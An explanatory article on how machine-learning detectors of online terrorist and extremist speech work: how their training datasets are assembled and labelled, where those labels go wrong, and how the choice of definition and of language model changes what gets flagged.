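# Detecting extremist and terrorist speech online with machine learning: how the datasets are built and how the detectors can be misused

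## What does a detector of terrorist speech do?

A detector of terrorist speech is a computer program that estimates whether a piece of online material, such as a post, a video or a whole account, promotes, incites or assists terrorism. Social media companies use these programs to find posts to remove. Police forces and intelligence agencies use them to look for threats, and academics use them to study how violent movements argue and recruit. Much of the research has dealt with jihadist groups, above all Islamic State (IS, or ISIS), which seized territory in Iraq and Syria in 2014 and recruited abroad through Twitter. Less of the research has dealt with far-right material.

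The argument for automation is that users post more than any staff could check. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, cite averages of 360,000 posts a minute on X (formerly Twitter) and more than 500 hours of new video a minute on YouTube. A company therefore has to decide which items its software should send to a person for review and which the software may act on alone.

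### One post, from upload to decision

Suppose a user uploads a still from an Islamic State video with the caption "The caliphate remains. Message me if you want to help the brothers." The platform can check the post in two ways before anyone reports it.

Matching compares the image with a database of files that people have already identified as terrorist propaganda. The software converts the image into a short code called a hash and looks for the same or a very similar code in the database. If it finds one, it can block the upload at once. Matching cannot catch a picture that nobody has catalogued, and it cannot distinguish a reporter who publishes the same still in a news story from the recruiter. It is simpler than companies' talk of AI suggests, but platforms rely on it heavily. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, whom Macdonald and colleagues quote, judged in 2020 that the overwhelming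 majority of what platforms identify automatically is copies of content that a human moderator has already reviewed.

Classification deals with new material, in this case the caption. A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to assign items to categories, and it usually produces a score. The caption might get 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score has no effect until the company sets a threshold. *Hard Questions* (Bickert and Fishman, 2018) describes how this worked at Facebook (now Meta), where the two headed policy and counterterrorism. The tool scored posts for signs of support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda, and reviewers checked the highest-scoring posts first. The software removed a post without human review only when its confidence was high enough that the company expected it to be more accurate than its reviewers.

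The company in effect sets two thresholds. If it automatically removes posts scoring above 0.98 and sends those between 0.60 and 0.98 to a reviewer, the caption goes to a reviewer. Lowering the 0.60 threshold would send reviewers more real propaganda but also many more harmless posts, and raising it would do the reverse. Someone at the company has to decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept. The ranking seems to have helped. Bickert and Fishman called it critical to cutting the time that terrorist content reported by users stayed up, from 43 hours in early 2018 to 18 hours by the third quarter of that year.

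Meta orders the queue by the score, how much harm a post could do, and how fast people are sharing it. When the invented post reaches the top, a reviewer reads the caption together with the picture and sees that it asks people to help a terrorist group, so Meta removes it. The same reviewer would probably have left it up if the caption had read "This is what IS supporters are posting today". After removing a post, Meta may also disable the account, and the user can appeal. In the rare cases where staff see a possibility of imminent harm, they inform the police.

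The reviewer's decision also goes back into the system as a new example. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) described early experiments of this kind, using text that the company had already removed for praising or supporting terrorist organisations. This loop supplies new examples with little extra work, but the classifier will also learn any mistake that reviewers make consistently.

People are now doing less of this work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move more enforcement to newer AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools under test use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. People will still decide appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026)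 says a system takes over only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in testing. The early results Meta has published cover scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. Meta also lists terrorism as a target but gives no figure for it.

### Training a classifier and counting its mistakes

A classifier learns from examples called training data. Each example has a label, such as "terrorist" or "not terrorist", assigned either by a person (an annotator) or by a rule, for instance one that labels every post from a certain account "terrorist". The program then searches for the features that best separate the categories: words, hashtags, posting times, links to other accounts. Developers hold back some of the labelled examples as a test set, run the finished classifier on them, and compare its output with the labels.

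Testing a detector against labelled data measures only how well its output agrees with the labels. Fernandez and Alani, in *Artificial Intelligence and Online Extremism*, warn that many datasets in this field include journalists or peaceful religious users labelled "radical", and that classifiers trained on them may not perform as well as their developers report.

The usual measures all come from four counts. Here is an invented test on 1,000 posts, of which 100 carry the label "terrorist":

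| | Labelled terrorist | Labelled not terrorist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are actually terrorist posts (80 of 125, or 64%). Recall is the share of all terrorist posts that the classifier flagged (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flagged (45 of 900, or 5%). Readers often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which in this table is 36% (45 of 125). That share would be higher on real platforms, where terrorist posts are rarer than the one in ten used here.

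F1 combines precision and recall by dividing twice their product by their sum. For the terrorist category it is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. For the harmless category, with a precision of 855/875 and a recall of 855/900, it is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.84. *Down the Rabbit Hole*, a review of 51 studies by Govers, Feldman and colleagues (2021), found that researchers typically report macro-F1. There is good reason to prefer it to simple accuracy, because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 900 of the 1,000 posts, an accuracy of 90%, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47. Even so, more than a third of a system's flags can be false when its macro-F1 is 0.84.

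### Posts, accounts and predictions

The detectors described so far classify individual posts, which is the most common task and the one in 69% of the studies that Govers and colleagues reviewed. Two other tasks use similar methods to assess a person.

Judging an account means deciding from its profile, posting history and network of followers whether its owner supports a group. J. M. Berger and Jonathan Morgan did this for Islamic State on Twitter in 2015. According to Fernandez and Alani, Berger and Morgan trained a classifier on 6,000 accounts that people had labelled as supporters or non-supporters, and it correctly classified 94% of another 1,574 accounts. The classifier relied on profile descriptions, which were available for only about 70% of accounts.

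Other detectors try to predict what somebody will do or come to believe. Walid Magdy and colleagues identified 57,000 Twitter users who had mentioned Islamic State and sorted them into supporters and opponents by whether they used the group's full name or its abbreviation. They then trained a classifier on what these users had written before they first named the group, and concluded that it could predict which side they would take. *Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity* (2016), by Emilio Ferrara and colleagues, describes an attempt to detect extremist users and then predict which of their followers would pass on extremist content or interact with them.

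These studies predict a stance, a retweet or a reply. None predicts violence, which is a large step further. *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a guide by the United Nations bodies UNICRI and UNCCT for police in South and South-East Asia, says that algorithms that predict an individual's behaviour will probably remain of very limited value because human behaviour is too unpredictable. Macdonald and colleagues exclude the identification of people on a path to radicalisation from their report because they consider it a different and even harder problem.

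Errors also do more harm when a classifier labels people rather than posts. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but Fernandez and Alani point out that a person wrongly marked as an extremist may come under surveillance or police investigation.

### Who acts on a flag

A platform can respond to a flag by removing the post, limiting its visibility or closing the account. Police have less direct power over what stays online, so several forces, and the European Union's police agency Europol, run internet referral units. Their officers look for terrorist material and report it through the platform's flagging tools as a breach of its terms. In a single day of this work in 2020, according to UNICRI and UNCCT, Europol and 17 member states assessed 1,906 links on 180 platforms and websites. Software that picks out material for these officers to review does much the same job as the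 platform's classifier.

Investigators and intelligence agencies want a flag to give them a lead. The start-up INSIKT Intelligence, for example, analyses the text and connections of public social media accounts to point law enforcement to possible threats. UNICRI and UNCCT caution that predictive tools produce probabilities rather than actionable evidence, though the results may point an investigator to a pattern worth checking. A border authority could use the same score when deciding whether to grant a visa or allow entry. Detection also has gentler uses. The British company Moonshot responds to searches for extremist material with advertisements that lead to videos refuting the propaganda.

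Researchers mostly use detectors to count and describe extremist and terrorist speech. Their flags seldom affect anyone directly, but any other user of detectors can use the datasets and models that researchers produce.

A detector's target depends on how "terrorist content" or "extremist content" is defined. Terrorist content has legal definitions because the law imposes duties concerning it. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, authorities can order a platform to remove such material within an hour, so the regulation has to specify what it covers: material that incites, solicits or threatens a terrorist offence, gives instruction for one, or solicits participation in a terrorist group. It exempts publication for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism. States still disagree about what terrorism is, but a jurisdiction usually has a definition that its courts can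 apply. "Extremist" describes how far a belief is from the mainstream or how hostile it is to other people, and neither governments nor scholars agree on its definition. Much extremist speech is also lawful. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) note in *Beyond the pale* that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom bans it as such, although the British government keeps an official definition so that it can avoid giving extremists funding or a platform.

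### From web forums to language models

The earliest work served security analysts. Correa and Sureka (2013), in *Solutions to Detect and Analyze Online Radicalization*, reviewed 40 papers from 2003 to 2011, writing for police analysts who spend their days searching YouTube by hand. The most popular technique began with a list of known extremist websites and followed their links to further sites. Experts discarded the irrelevant ones, and a program downloaded the rest. The Dark Web project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, collected jihadist and American hate forums this way. Text classifiers existed but were small; one from 2006 sorted 648 Arabic web documents into terrorist and non-terrorist.

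Islamic State's supporters began posting publicly on Twitter in great numbers around 2014. Researchers gathered their tweets and trained classifiers on word frequencies, hashtags, sentiment and posting times. Michael Ashcroft and colleagues built one of these classifiers in 2015 and concluded that automatic detection was workable but could never replace human analysts. Platforms also prioritised Islamic State. Facebook acknowledged in *Combating Hate and Extremism* (2019) that it had first aimed its detection at global groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

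The classifiers of that period mostly ignored word order. "ISIS attacked the city" and "the city attacked ISIS" contain the same words, so a program that only counts words cannot tell them apart. Transformers, a design that became common after Google released its BERT model in 2018, represent each word based on the words around it. By 2021 BERT had the highest average macro-F1 across the seven benchmark datasets that Govers and colleagues compared, and older methods trailed by roughly 0.2. Those benchmarks consist largely of racist, sexist and otherwise abusive posts, so BERT's lead may be larger or smaller on terrorist propaganda.

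Large language models removed the need for special training. The user puts a definition and a post in the prompt and asks whether the post fits the definition. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that large commercial models often label explicit abuse the same way human moderators do. Extremist writing is often not explicit, so *IYKYK* (2025) tested whether seven models could recognise coded in-group terms, find them in posts and define them.

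Nikolaev and Mattheis tried the method on 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. Given the same definition of extremism, Meta's Llama 3.3 picked out 1,356 documents and Google's Gemma 4 picked out 301. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, confirmed 286 of Llama's selections and 176 of Gemma's. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had accepted under one of three definitions. She judged ten of them extremist. Six others were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news articles. Thirty documents are too few for a reliable error rate, but the results show that agreement between two models can't replace review by an expert.

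## Where do the example posts come from?

Developers need labelled examples to train a classifier, and to test even a large language model. But terrorist posts are so rare that a researcher reading tweets at random would find very few. As a shortcut, research teams search for a hashtag, trace the connections of known extremists or obtain a list of suspended accounts. They then label what they find "extremist" because of how they found it.

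Some teams then check the labels by hand. Fernandez and Alani found that others check only a sample or none, and that the checkers are generally students or paid online workers rather than experts. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends heavily on whether the assumption behind the shortcut is right, and on who else the shortcut brings in.

### Hashtags and names

In *Using KNN and SVM Based One-Class Classifier for Detecting Online Radicalization on Twitter*, Agarwal and Sureka (2015) tried to find tweets that promote hate and extremism. According to Fernandez and Alani, Agarwal and Sureka filtered two large collections of tweets with a list of hashtags that included #Terrorism, #Extremist and #Islamophobia, to get 10,486 training examples. This assumes that a tweet with such a hashtag probably promotes extremism. But people also use #Islamophobia to protest against hostility towards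 Muslims, and #Terrorism appears on news reports and on messages of sympathy after an attack. The hashtags were only the starting point of a semi-supervised procedure, in which a program extends a small set of labels to similar unlabelled items. However, if the starting set contains protests against Islamophobia, the program will label similar protests as extremist too.

The name a tweet uses for Islamic State is a better clue to whether it supports the group. Magdy, Darwish and Weber (2015), in *#FailedRevolutions*, collected 3.1 million Arabic tweets that mentioned the group between October and December 2014. Their rule was that supporters write out the group's full name and opponents use its Arabic acronym, Daesh. To test this, they had a native Arabic speaker read a random sample of 1,000 tweets for each form. Of the tweets with the full name, 93.1% supported the group, 1.2% opposed it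 and the rest were neutral reports or spam. The acronym was less reliable, with 77.3% of those tweets opposing the group and 7.5% supporting it.

To reduce the errors, Magdy and colleagues labelled users instead of single tweets. They kept only people who had mentioned the group at least ten times and had used one form of the name in at least 70% of those tweets. This gave them 11,332 supporters and 45,628 opponents. The same reader then checked 50 users from each side and found every label correct. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, or nearly 700 wrongly labelled supporters. The rule works only in Arabic. English-language newspapers routinely write "Islamic State", so applying the rule to English tweets would label many journalists as supporters.

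### Friends and followers

Other researchers start from known extremist accounts, called seed accounts, and follow their connections to find more. They assume that people connected to extremists tend to be extremists themselves, and the choice of connections matters a great deal.

J. M. Berger spent much of 2014 gathering about 4,700 accounts of Islamic State supporters. For *The ISIS Twitter Census*, Berger and Morgan (2015) chose 454 of these as seeds, all recently active and following no more than 500 other accounts. They then collected every account that the seeds followed, reasoning that any supporter of importance would eventually be followed by at least one other supporter. They deliberately avoided follower lists because researchers, spies and adversaries follow extremists to watch them. Fernandez and Alani's review instead describes the collected accounts as followers of the seeds.

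The seeds led to 49,379 accounts, many of which did not belong to supporters despite this precaution. In a random sample of 1,000 accounts from an almost identical collection, 65% clearly belonged to supporters, 5% were ambiguous and 30% did not belong to supporters. The non-supporters in the data included journalists, researchers, members of rival jihadist groups, and services such as YouTube.

Berger and Morgan therefore added a second stage. They removed bots and accounts with more than 50,000 followers, then ranked the remaining 43,538 accounts by how deeply each was embedded in the network. An account scored higher if it had many followers inside the network and few outside it, and if it belonged to a group whose members all followed one another. They kept the top 20,000 and estimated that 93% were supporters, which means roughly 1,400 accounts were not. The share of supporters fell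 to 77% between places 20,000 and 30,000, and to 29% below that.

The check behind these figures was partly circular. When an account's tweets and profile did not show whether it belonged to a supporter, the coders looked at who followed it and whom it followed. The ranking used the same connections, so an account with few tweets but many connections to supporters could be ranked highly and then coded as a supporter for the same reason. Berger and Morgan also presumed that any account Twitter had suspended belonged to a supporter. However, their coders counted only open support, so they probably classed many covert supporters as non-supporters.

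Researchers at George Washington University built a white nationalist dataset from the Twitter followers of the movement's most prominent organisations and leaders, but follower lists like this also include onlookers. Rowe and Saif (2016), in *Mining Pro-ISIS Radicalisation Signals from Social Media Users*, give a rough idea of how many. According to Fernandez and Alani, they began with 512 accounts that an earlier study had identified as radical and collected their followers in Europe. They examined 154,000 users in all. According to Lancaster University (2016), where Rowe worked, a user counted as pro-ISIS if they used words from a list of pro-ISIS terms more than five times, or shared material from known pro-ISIS accounts or from accounts suspended for supporting the group. Only 727 people, about one in 200, met this test, so treating every follower as a supporter would have mislabelled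 nearly all of the dataset by Rowe and Saif's own criterion.

A journalist or academic who regularly quotes Islamic State, or shares its videos to expose them, could also meet the criterion. Users wrote more often about Allah, Muslims and the Quran after they had begun to show pro-ISIS signals, but one of those signals was a change of vocabulary, so some of the shift may come from how Rowe and Saif selected the users. In 2017, Saif used 566 of the accounts as positive examples for another classifier, so any labelling mistakes among them carried over.

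### Accounts that Twitter suspended

An account's suspension can serve as a label, since the platform has already judged the account. In *Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity*, Ferrara and colleagues used 25,538 accounts from a public list compiled by the Lucky Troll Club, a volunteer project that recruited people with expertise in Arabic to find and report Islamic State accounts. Twitter suspended all of these accounts between January and June 2015. Each label therefore rests on two judgements, the volunteer's and Twitter's, which is more than most datasets offer. A label is still wrong if a volunteer reported a journalist or a rival jihadist and Twitter suspended the account. Outsiders can't easily find such cases because, as Berger and Morgan pointed out at the time, the companies did not disclose how they applied suspensions.

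Suspended accounts are also an unusual sample of supporters. Berger and Morgan compared the 678 accounts in their top 20,000 that Twitter had suspended by January 2015 with those it had not. The suspended accounts had posted 46.6 tweets a day on average, against 14.5 for the others, and had about twice as many followers. A dataset of suspensions therefore over-represents supporters who post often and have many followers. It probably also under-represents other jihadist groups. *Disrupting Daesh*, which measured the removal of accounts and content, found that some jihadists on Twitter faced less disruption than Islamic State.

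The suspensions may also have affected what the classifier learned. Ferrara and colleagues drew their tweets from an archive holding about a tenth of all Twitter traffic. It contained 3.4 million tweets by the suspended accounts, about 133 each, and 29 million by the comparison group of 25,000 randomly chosen followers of those accounts, nearly 1,170 each. When the team trained the classifier on earlier months and tested it on later ones, the number of tweets was the most useful feature for detecting extremists. Ferrara and colleagues suggested that extremists are more active than average users, but the suspended accounts had far fewer tweets each than the comparison group. Suspension had stopped them from tweeting, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise accounts that Twitter had already caught.

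### Magazines, forums and the Kaggle tweets

Official propaganda has a known source. Vergani and Bliuc, whose work Fernandez and Alani summarise, ran the first 11 issues of Islamic State's English-language magazine *Dabiq* through a program that counts words by psychological category. They found emotional language, frequent mentions of death, women and religion, and the kind of internet abbreviations young readers use. Other researchers have drawn word lists from the magazine and searched tweets for the same language.

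This method assumes that everything the group publishes is extremist. The assumption is reasonable for a whole issue but not for every sentence, since *Dabiq* also quoted scripture and reprinted statements by Western politicians. If a program splits the magazine into sentences and labels them all "extremist", the label will also apply to verses that any devout Muslim might post. Long, edited articles are also a poor guide to how supporters write in short messages.

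Forum archives are much larger. Scrivens (2024), in *Data Collection in Online Terrorism and Extremism Research*, lists over 13 million messages from 28 jihadist forums in the Dark Web project's collection. A second archive, the Dark Crawler, holds more than 11 million posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and 49 million from 11 right-wing extremist sections of Reddit. Anyone who uses such an archive as positive examples assumes that posts in extremist places are extremist, which can be badly wrong. In 2009 Bermingham and colleagues examined 135,000 comments connected with a YouTube group whose declared purpose was converting infidels. According to Fernandez and Alani, they found that the group mostly discussed religion and was not devoted to radicalisation.

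For researchers who can't collect their own data, the easiest option has been a dataset of about 17,000 tweets by pro-ISIS users, available on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. Fernandez and Alani describe three studies that used it, two of them co-written by Fernandez. The labels apply to users rather than individual tweets, so training a classifier on single tweets means treating everything a supporter writes as a positive example, including greetings and links to the news. Fernandez and Alani give examples of harmless material labelled "radical" in the field's datasets: the headline "Islamic State hacks Swedish radio station", a saying about prayer and the Qur'an, and a tweet arguing, against Islamic State, that armed jihad is for defence and not for founding a caliphate.

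Reusing a dataset makes studies easier to compare, which this field badly needs. But three studies that use the same 17,000 tweets also share any errors in them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### What the negative class teaches

A classifier learns whatever separates the extremist posts from the harmless ones in its training data, so the choice of harmless posts matters as much as the choice of extremist ones. The invented figures below show how many posts in each set of 1,000 contain a given phrase.

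| Phrase | Jihadist posts | Random posts | Devout Muslim posts | Posts reporting on or opposing IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Allah" | 400 | 8 | 450 | 80 |
| "Islamic State" | 300 | 6 | 6 | 350 |
| "join the caliphate" | 60 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the developers train the classifier on the jihadist and random posts, all three phrases will look equally good as predictors, since about 98% of the posts containing any one of them are jihadist. "Allah" is the most common, so the classifier will rely on it most. A program that flagged every post containing that word would wrongly flag only 8 in 1,000 random posts, but 450 in 1,000 posts by devout Muslims. The developers would not notice this higher error rate, because the harmless posts in their test set are random too.

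If developers use devout posts as the negative class instead, "Allah" no longer helps the classifier, because it appears slightly more often in the harmless posts than in the jihadist ones. But 98% of the posts containing "Islamic State" are still jihadist, so the classifier will flag news about the group. When the harmless posts report on the group or oppose it, that phrase stops helping too. Only the call to join remains a strong sign, since 60 of the 64 posts that contain it (94%) are jihadist. But there are 1,000 jihadist posts in total, so the classifier has to find subtler signs for the other 940. Developers who include all three kinds of harmless post will probably report a lower score but have a more useful detector.

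Most of the detection studies that Fernandez and Alani reviewed used random posts or users as the negative class. Agarwal and Sureka trained on positive examples alone (the "one-class" in their title), so their program could not learn from its training that peaceful people also write about religion and war. They concluded that religious and war-related words are strong signs of a hate-promoting tweet. The invented table shows why we can infer little about devout users from such a result, even if it holds in their data.

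Some teams chose harder comparisons. Ashcroft and colleagues used tweets from accounts that people had identified as anti-ISIS, alongside random tweets. Fernandez and Alani compared the Kaggle file with 122,000 tweets by general users, chosen for similar vocabulary. They concede that nobody verified whether these users included journalists and peaceful believers or were just people who had once used the same words. Other researchers have put ordinary religious tweets in a separate category.

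Magdy and colleagues compared supporters of Islamic State with opponents who also wrote in Arabic, which largely prevented the program from using religion as a shortcut. Only three of the 50 hashtags that best predicted later support were religious. Most concerned the Arab Spring and opposition to governments in the region, including a hashtag for Mohamed Morsi, Egypt's ousted president, and others about prisoners. Magdy and colleagues took this as evidence that support for the group grew out of frustration with failed revolutions, and they may well be right. But relying on these hashtags creates a new problem for a detector, because it learns to treat political dissent as a warning sign.

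Their negative class was not harmless either. The second most distinctive hashtag among current opponents of Islamic State named the Nusra Front, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria and an enemy of Islamic State. A program trained on these labels can distinguish the two sides, but using it as a general detector of terrorist content would be a mistake, because it would treat enthusiasm for the Nusra Front as a sign that content is harmless.

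The comparison group in Ferrara's study carries a similar risk. Followers of Islamic State accounts are harder to tell apart from supporters than random users are, since many of them watch the same material. But some may have been supporters whom no volunteer had yet reported. The program would then learn from real supporters labelled "regular", and the test would count an error each time the program correctly identified one.

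Differences in dates can mislead a classifier. Lara-Cabrera and colleagues compared pro-ISIS tweets with random tweets from a different period. Fernandez and Alani warn that a classifier trained on such data may separate the groups by the politicians they mention, because the news had changed between the two periods.

### Narrow samples and missing accounts

The most direct criticism of these practices is Parekh and colleagues' 2018 paper *Studying Jihadists on Social Media*, which examined how researchers had gathered Twitter data on jihadists. They concluded that the methods were prone to sampling bias and that the teams had not filtered or validated their data enough to support reliable conclusions. Fernandez and Alani quote their statement that "nobody knows how many irrelevant accounts are present in past studies". This is fair to the studies that published no check, but a little hard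 on Berger and Morgan, who published an error estimate, and on Magdy and colleagues, who checked a hundred users.

The samples are also narrow, which correct labels would not fix. Berger and Morgan collected their data in October and November 2014, Magdy and colleagues collected theirs from October to December 2014, and the tweets in Ferrara's study date from January to June 2015. Three of the field's main datasets therefore come from the same nine months, when Islamic State was holding cities and winning battles. A classifier trained on them may learn to treat the name of a captured town as a sign of support. After the group loses the town, the name may appear mainly in posts celebrating its liberation. This is one cause of drift, the loss of accuracy as language and events change.

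Word lists restrict a sample in a similar way. A list finds people who use its terms and misses those who write in another language or belong to a subgroup with its own slang. For instance, the supporters in Magdy's data called the besieged Syrian town of Kobani "Ein al-Islam", while other Arabic speakers called it "Ein al-Arab". A list with only one of these names would catch mostly posts from one side.

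The geographic coverage of these datasets is harder to check. Rowe and Saif studied Europe, while Magdy and colleagues studied people who wrote in Arabic, wherever they lived. Magdy and colleagues could identify a country for 24% of the opponents but only 4.4% of the supporters, who tended to leave the location blank or write something like "in the wide world", so researchers usually cannot tell which countries are missing from such a dataset.

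Some accounts also disappear before anyone can collect them. Magdy and colleagues identified 180,000 users between 13 October and 1 November 2014. By 17 November, about 15,000 of them had deleted their accounts, made them private or been suspended. The researchers concluded that their data probably leaned towards less offensive and less openly hateful users. The losses grew as Twitter became stricter. A study from George Washington University's Program on Extremism followed 1,782 English-language pro-IS accounts from February 2016 to 1 May 2017, and most lasted fewer than 50 days.

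Deletion also damages datasets after their publication. Researchers often share only the ID numbers of posts or accounts, partly because of privacy law and platform rules, so others must download the content again. If Twitter has since removed the recruiters but not the journalists, the second team will recover mainly the journalists who were included by mistake. Archives such as the one Ferrara used can preserve a sample, but Fernandez and Alani note that nobody knows what share of the removed material they hold. A supporter who returns under a new name has no posting history, which leaves an account classifier with little data. Islamic State supporters also moved many of their conversations to Telegram, where researchers can read only public channels and the groups they manage to join.

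### Datasets since 2021

Gaikwad and colleagues (2021), in *Online Extremism Detection*, reviewed 64 studies and found much the same faults. The research concentrated on Islamic State, and the field lacked public, balanced and unbiased datasets. They also found no good way to check the quality of a custom-built dataset without human readers.

*Multi-Ideology, Multiclass Online Extremism Dataset, and Its Evaluation Using Machine Learning* combines an existing Islamic State dataset, white supremacist posts from the social network Gab, and newer tweets on both ideologies. The combined dataset is therefore not concentrated on one group, and its three categories, propaganda, radicalisation and recruitment, have more equal numbers of posts. These labels are more useful than "extremist or not" because a platform may want to deal with a recruiter before it deals with someone repeating slogans. The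 best classifier reached an F1 of 0.67, so the three categories were hard to tell apart.

However, a merged dataset keeps the assumptions of the originals. If the older Islamic State collection contains devout users, the combined one will too. Gab posts and tweets also differ in length and style, so a program may partly learn to recognise the website instead of the ideology, although the newer tweets on white supremacy should reduce that risk. Because all three categories are kinds of extremism, the dataset is better suited to sorting material already judged extremist than to protecting ordinary users from false flags.

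Newer work also covers more languages, including an Arabic dataset by Aldera and colleagues (2021) and the multilingual COUNTER dataset. Training a detector on posts in their original language helps it recognize names and idioms that would be lost in translation. The negative class matters even more in Arabic because religious phrases are part of everyday conversation, and a detector that treats them as suspicious will constantly flag harmless posts.

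Language models can collect examples without a hashtag or a seed account. Nikolaev and Mattheis, for example, searched a general text collection with a written definition. This method finds material that no keyword list would. But it replaces the old assumption with a new one, that a post is extremist if a model labels it extremist, and that assumption held up poorly when Mattheis read a sample.

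None of these methods shows what the person behind an account has done. Scrivens describes a rare exception in which he and his colleagues interviewed a former violent extremist, who identified which users of a right-wing forum had been violent offline and which had not. The researchers then collected those users' posts with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically. These labels are based on personal knowledge instead of vocabulary or connections, but only an insider can supply them, and only for people the insider knew.

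## Who decides what is extremist, and do they agree?

Most research teams give their annotators a written definition of extremism or terrorism, since few know an insider who can tell them which users are dangerous. Whoever writes that definition decides much of what the classifier will later flag. Legislatures and courts define terrorism, but for extremism researchers use a government's definition, a scholar's or their own.

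When researchers write their own definition of extremism, it can leave out most of the subject. *Detecting Radical Text over Online Media using Deep Learning* (2019), by Kaur, Saini and Bansal, defines radicalisation as online activity that supports terrorism in the Indian subcontinent in the name of jihad or Islam. A Hindu nationalist who calls for the killing of Muslims is not radical by this definition, and labels based on it would not train a classifier to flag the call.

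A borrowed definition can go out of date. For *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), three raters from one team sorted 839 quotations into "centrist", "extremist" and "terrorist". The paper defines an extremist as someone vocally opposed to fundamental values, including democracy. This closely follows a definition that the British government had replaced in March 2024. The law firm Withers quotes the old definition in *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024).

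### Three definitions

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* describes extremism as promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn or replace Britain's liberal parliamentary democracy, or to create conditions in which others can do either. The accompanying guidance narrows this considerably. Holding any belief, protesting lawfully and campaigning to change the law are not extremism. Officials should look first for intent and, if that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances in six months. The definition has survived a change of government. Dan Jarvis (2026), a minister, said in March in a parliamentary answer headed *Radicalism* that the government was embedding it across departments.

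J. M. Berger, co-author of the census of Islamic State accounts, defined extremism in the book *Extremism* (2018) as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action can range from verbal attacks to discrimination to genocide, but extremists must see it as necessary under all conditions. War is therefore not automatically extremist, though a genocidal war is. Disapproving of a religion's teachings is not extremist either, but demanding the arrest or deportation of all its followers is.

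The third definition comes from the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid, and Nikolaev and Mattheis adapted it from a 2013 handbook. It describes extremism as political expression that the moderate mainstream of a democratic society does not accept. Under this definition, extremists tend to be antidemocratic, intolerant, fanatical, authoritarian and willing to use any means, including violence. In *Violent and Non-Violent Extremism* (2014), Schmid rejects the distinction between violent and non-violent extremists and offers twenty indicators for monitoring what extremists say and do. Annotators would find it hard to tell from one post whether its writer is fanatical or just angry.

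Three invented posts show where the definitions part. The verdicts are one reasonable reading of each text.

| Invented post | UK government | Berger | Schmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deport every follower of that religion" | Extremist | Extremist | Probably extremist |
| "Voting is a sin, because only God makes law" | Probably not | Not extremist | Possibly, as antidemocratic |
| The same call for deportation, from a popular governing party | Extremist on the wording | Extremist | Doubtful, if the mainstream accepts it |

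The last row illustrates a criticism that Berger (2024) makes in *The Social Construction of Extremism*. If extremism is defined by its distance from the mainstream, a movement that takes power stops being extremist even if its beliefs have not changed. Berger's own definition also applies to states, for example to the laws that enforced racial segregation in the United States. In The MIT Press Reader's *Anatomy of Extremism*, Berger uses it to analyse the conduct of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, in Minnesota. A government is unlikely to adopt a definition that its critics can apply to its own agencies, and a company that needs the government's goodwill may hesitate too.

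The research organisation ISD defines extremism as a belief system built on the supremacy of one identity group. *Redefining Extremism*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that all such definitions are inevitably subjective, because a country's history shapes what it regards as extreme.

### Four language models apply the definitions

How much does the choice of definition change what a detector finds? Nikolaev and Mattheis tested this on their 200,000 documents from Dolma. They gave each of four language models one definition at a time and asked for a yes or no on every document. They also ran a combined prompt, which asked whether a document met any of the three. These are the numbers of documents flagged:

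| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 | 1,058 | 587 | 1,262 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 | 680 | 519 | 986 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 | 329 | 315 | 526 |
| Gemma 4 | 301 | 205 | 195 | 390 |

The number of documents flagged depended more on the model than on the definition. Gemma flagged about one and a half times as many documents under Berger's definition as under the UK's, but Llama flagged four and a half times as many as Gemma under Berger's. Three of the models flagged the most documents under Berger's definition, while Qwen 2.5 flagged the fewest under it.

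The combined prompt tested consistency. A document that meets Berger's definition must also meet "any of the three", so if a model follows its instructions, the number in the last column can't be smaller than the others. Llama failed this test, rejecting 450 of the documents it had selected under Berger's definition when that definition appeared beside the other two. Qwen 2.5 was the most consistent and kept at least 96% of its selections under each definition. But it was not accurate, since GPT-4o mini confirmed only about a third of the documents that Qwen 2.5 had selected under Schmid's definition.

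Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that Schmid's definition and the UK's are almost equivalent in practice. This slightly overstates the agreement for Gemma, which flagged 246 documents under at least one of the two definitions but only 154 under both. The overlap was higher among the documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed, at 135 of 172. The definitions thus agree fairly well on clear cases but diverge on doubtful ones, where moderators most need a definition.

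Mattheis read 30 of the documents that Gemma selected, ten for each definition. She judged five of the ten selected using the UK definition to be extremist, compared with three for Schmid's and two for Berger's. These differences could easily be chance, because five out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 20% and 80%. She read the texts three times on different days, but nobody else checked her judgements. Nikolaev and Mattheis also had no practical way to check the documents that the models rejected, so they can't say how much extremist material the models missed.

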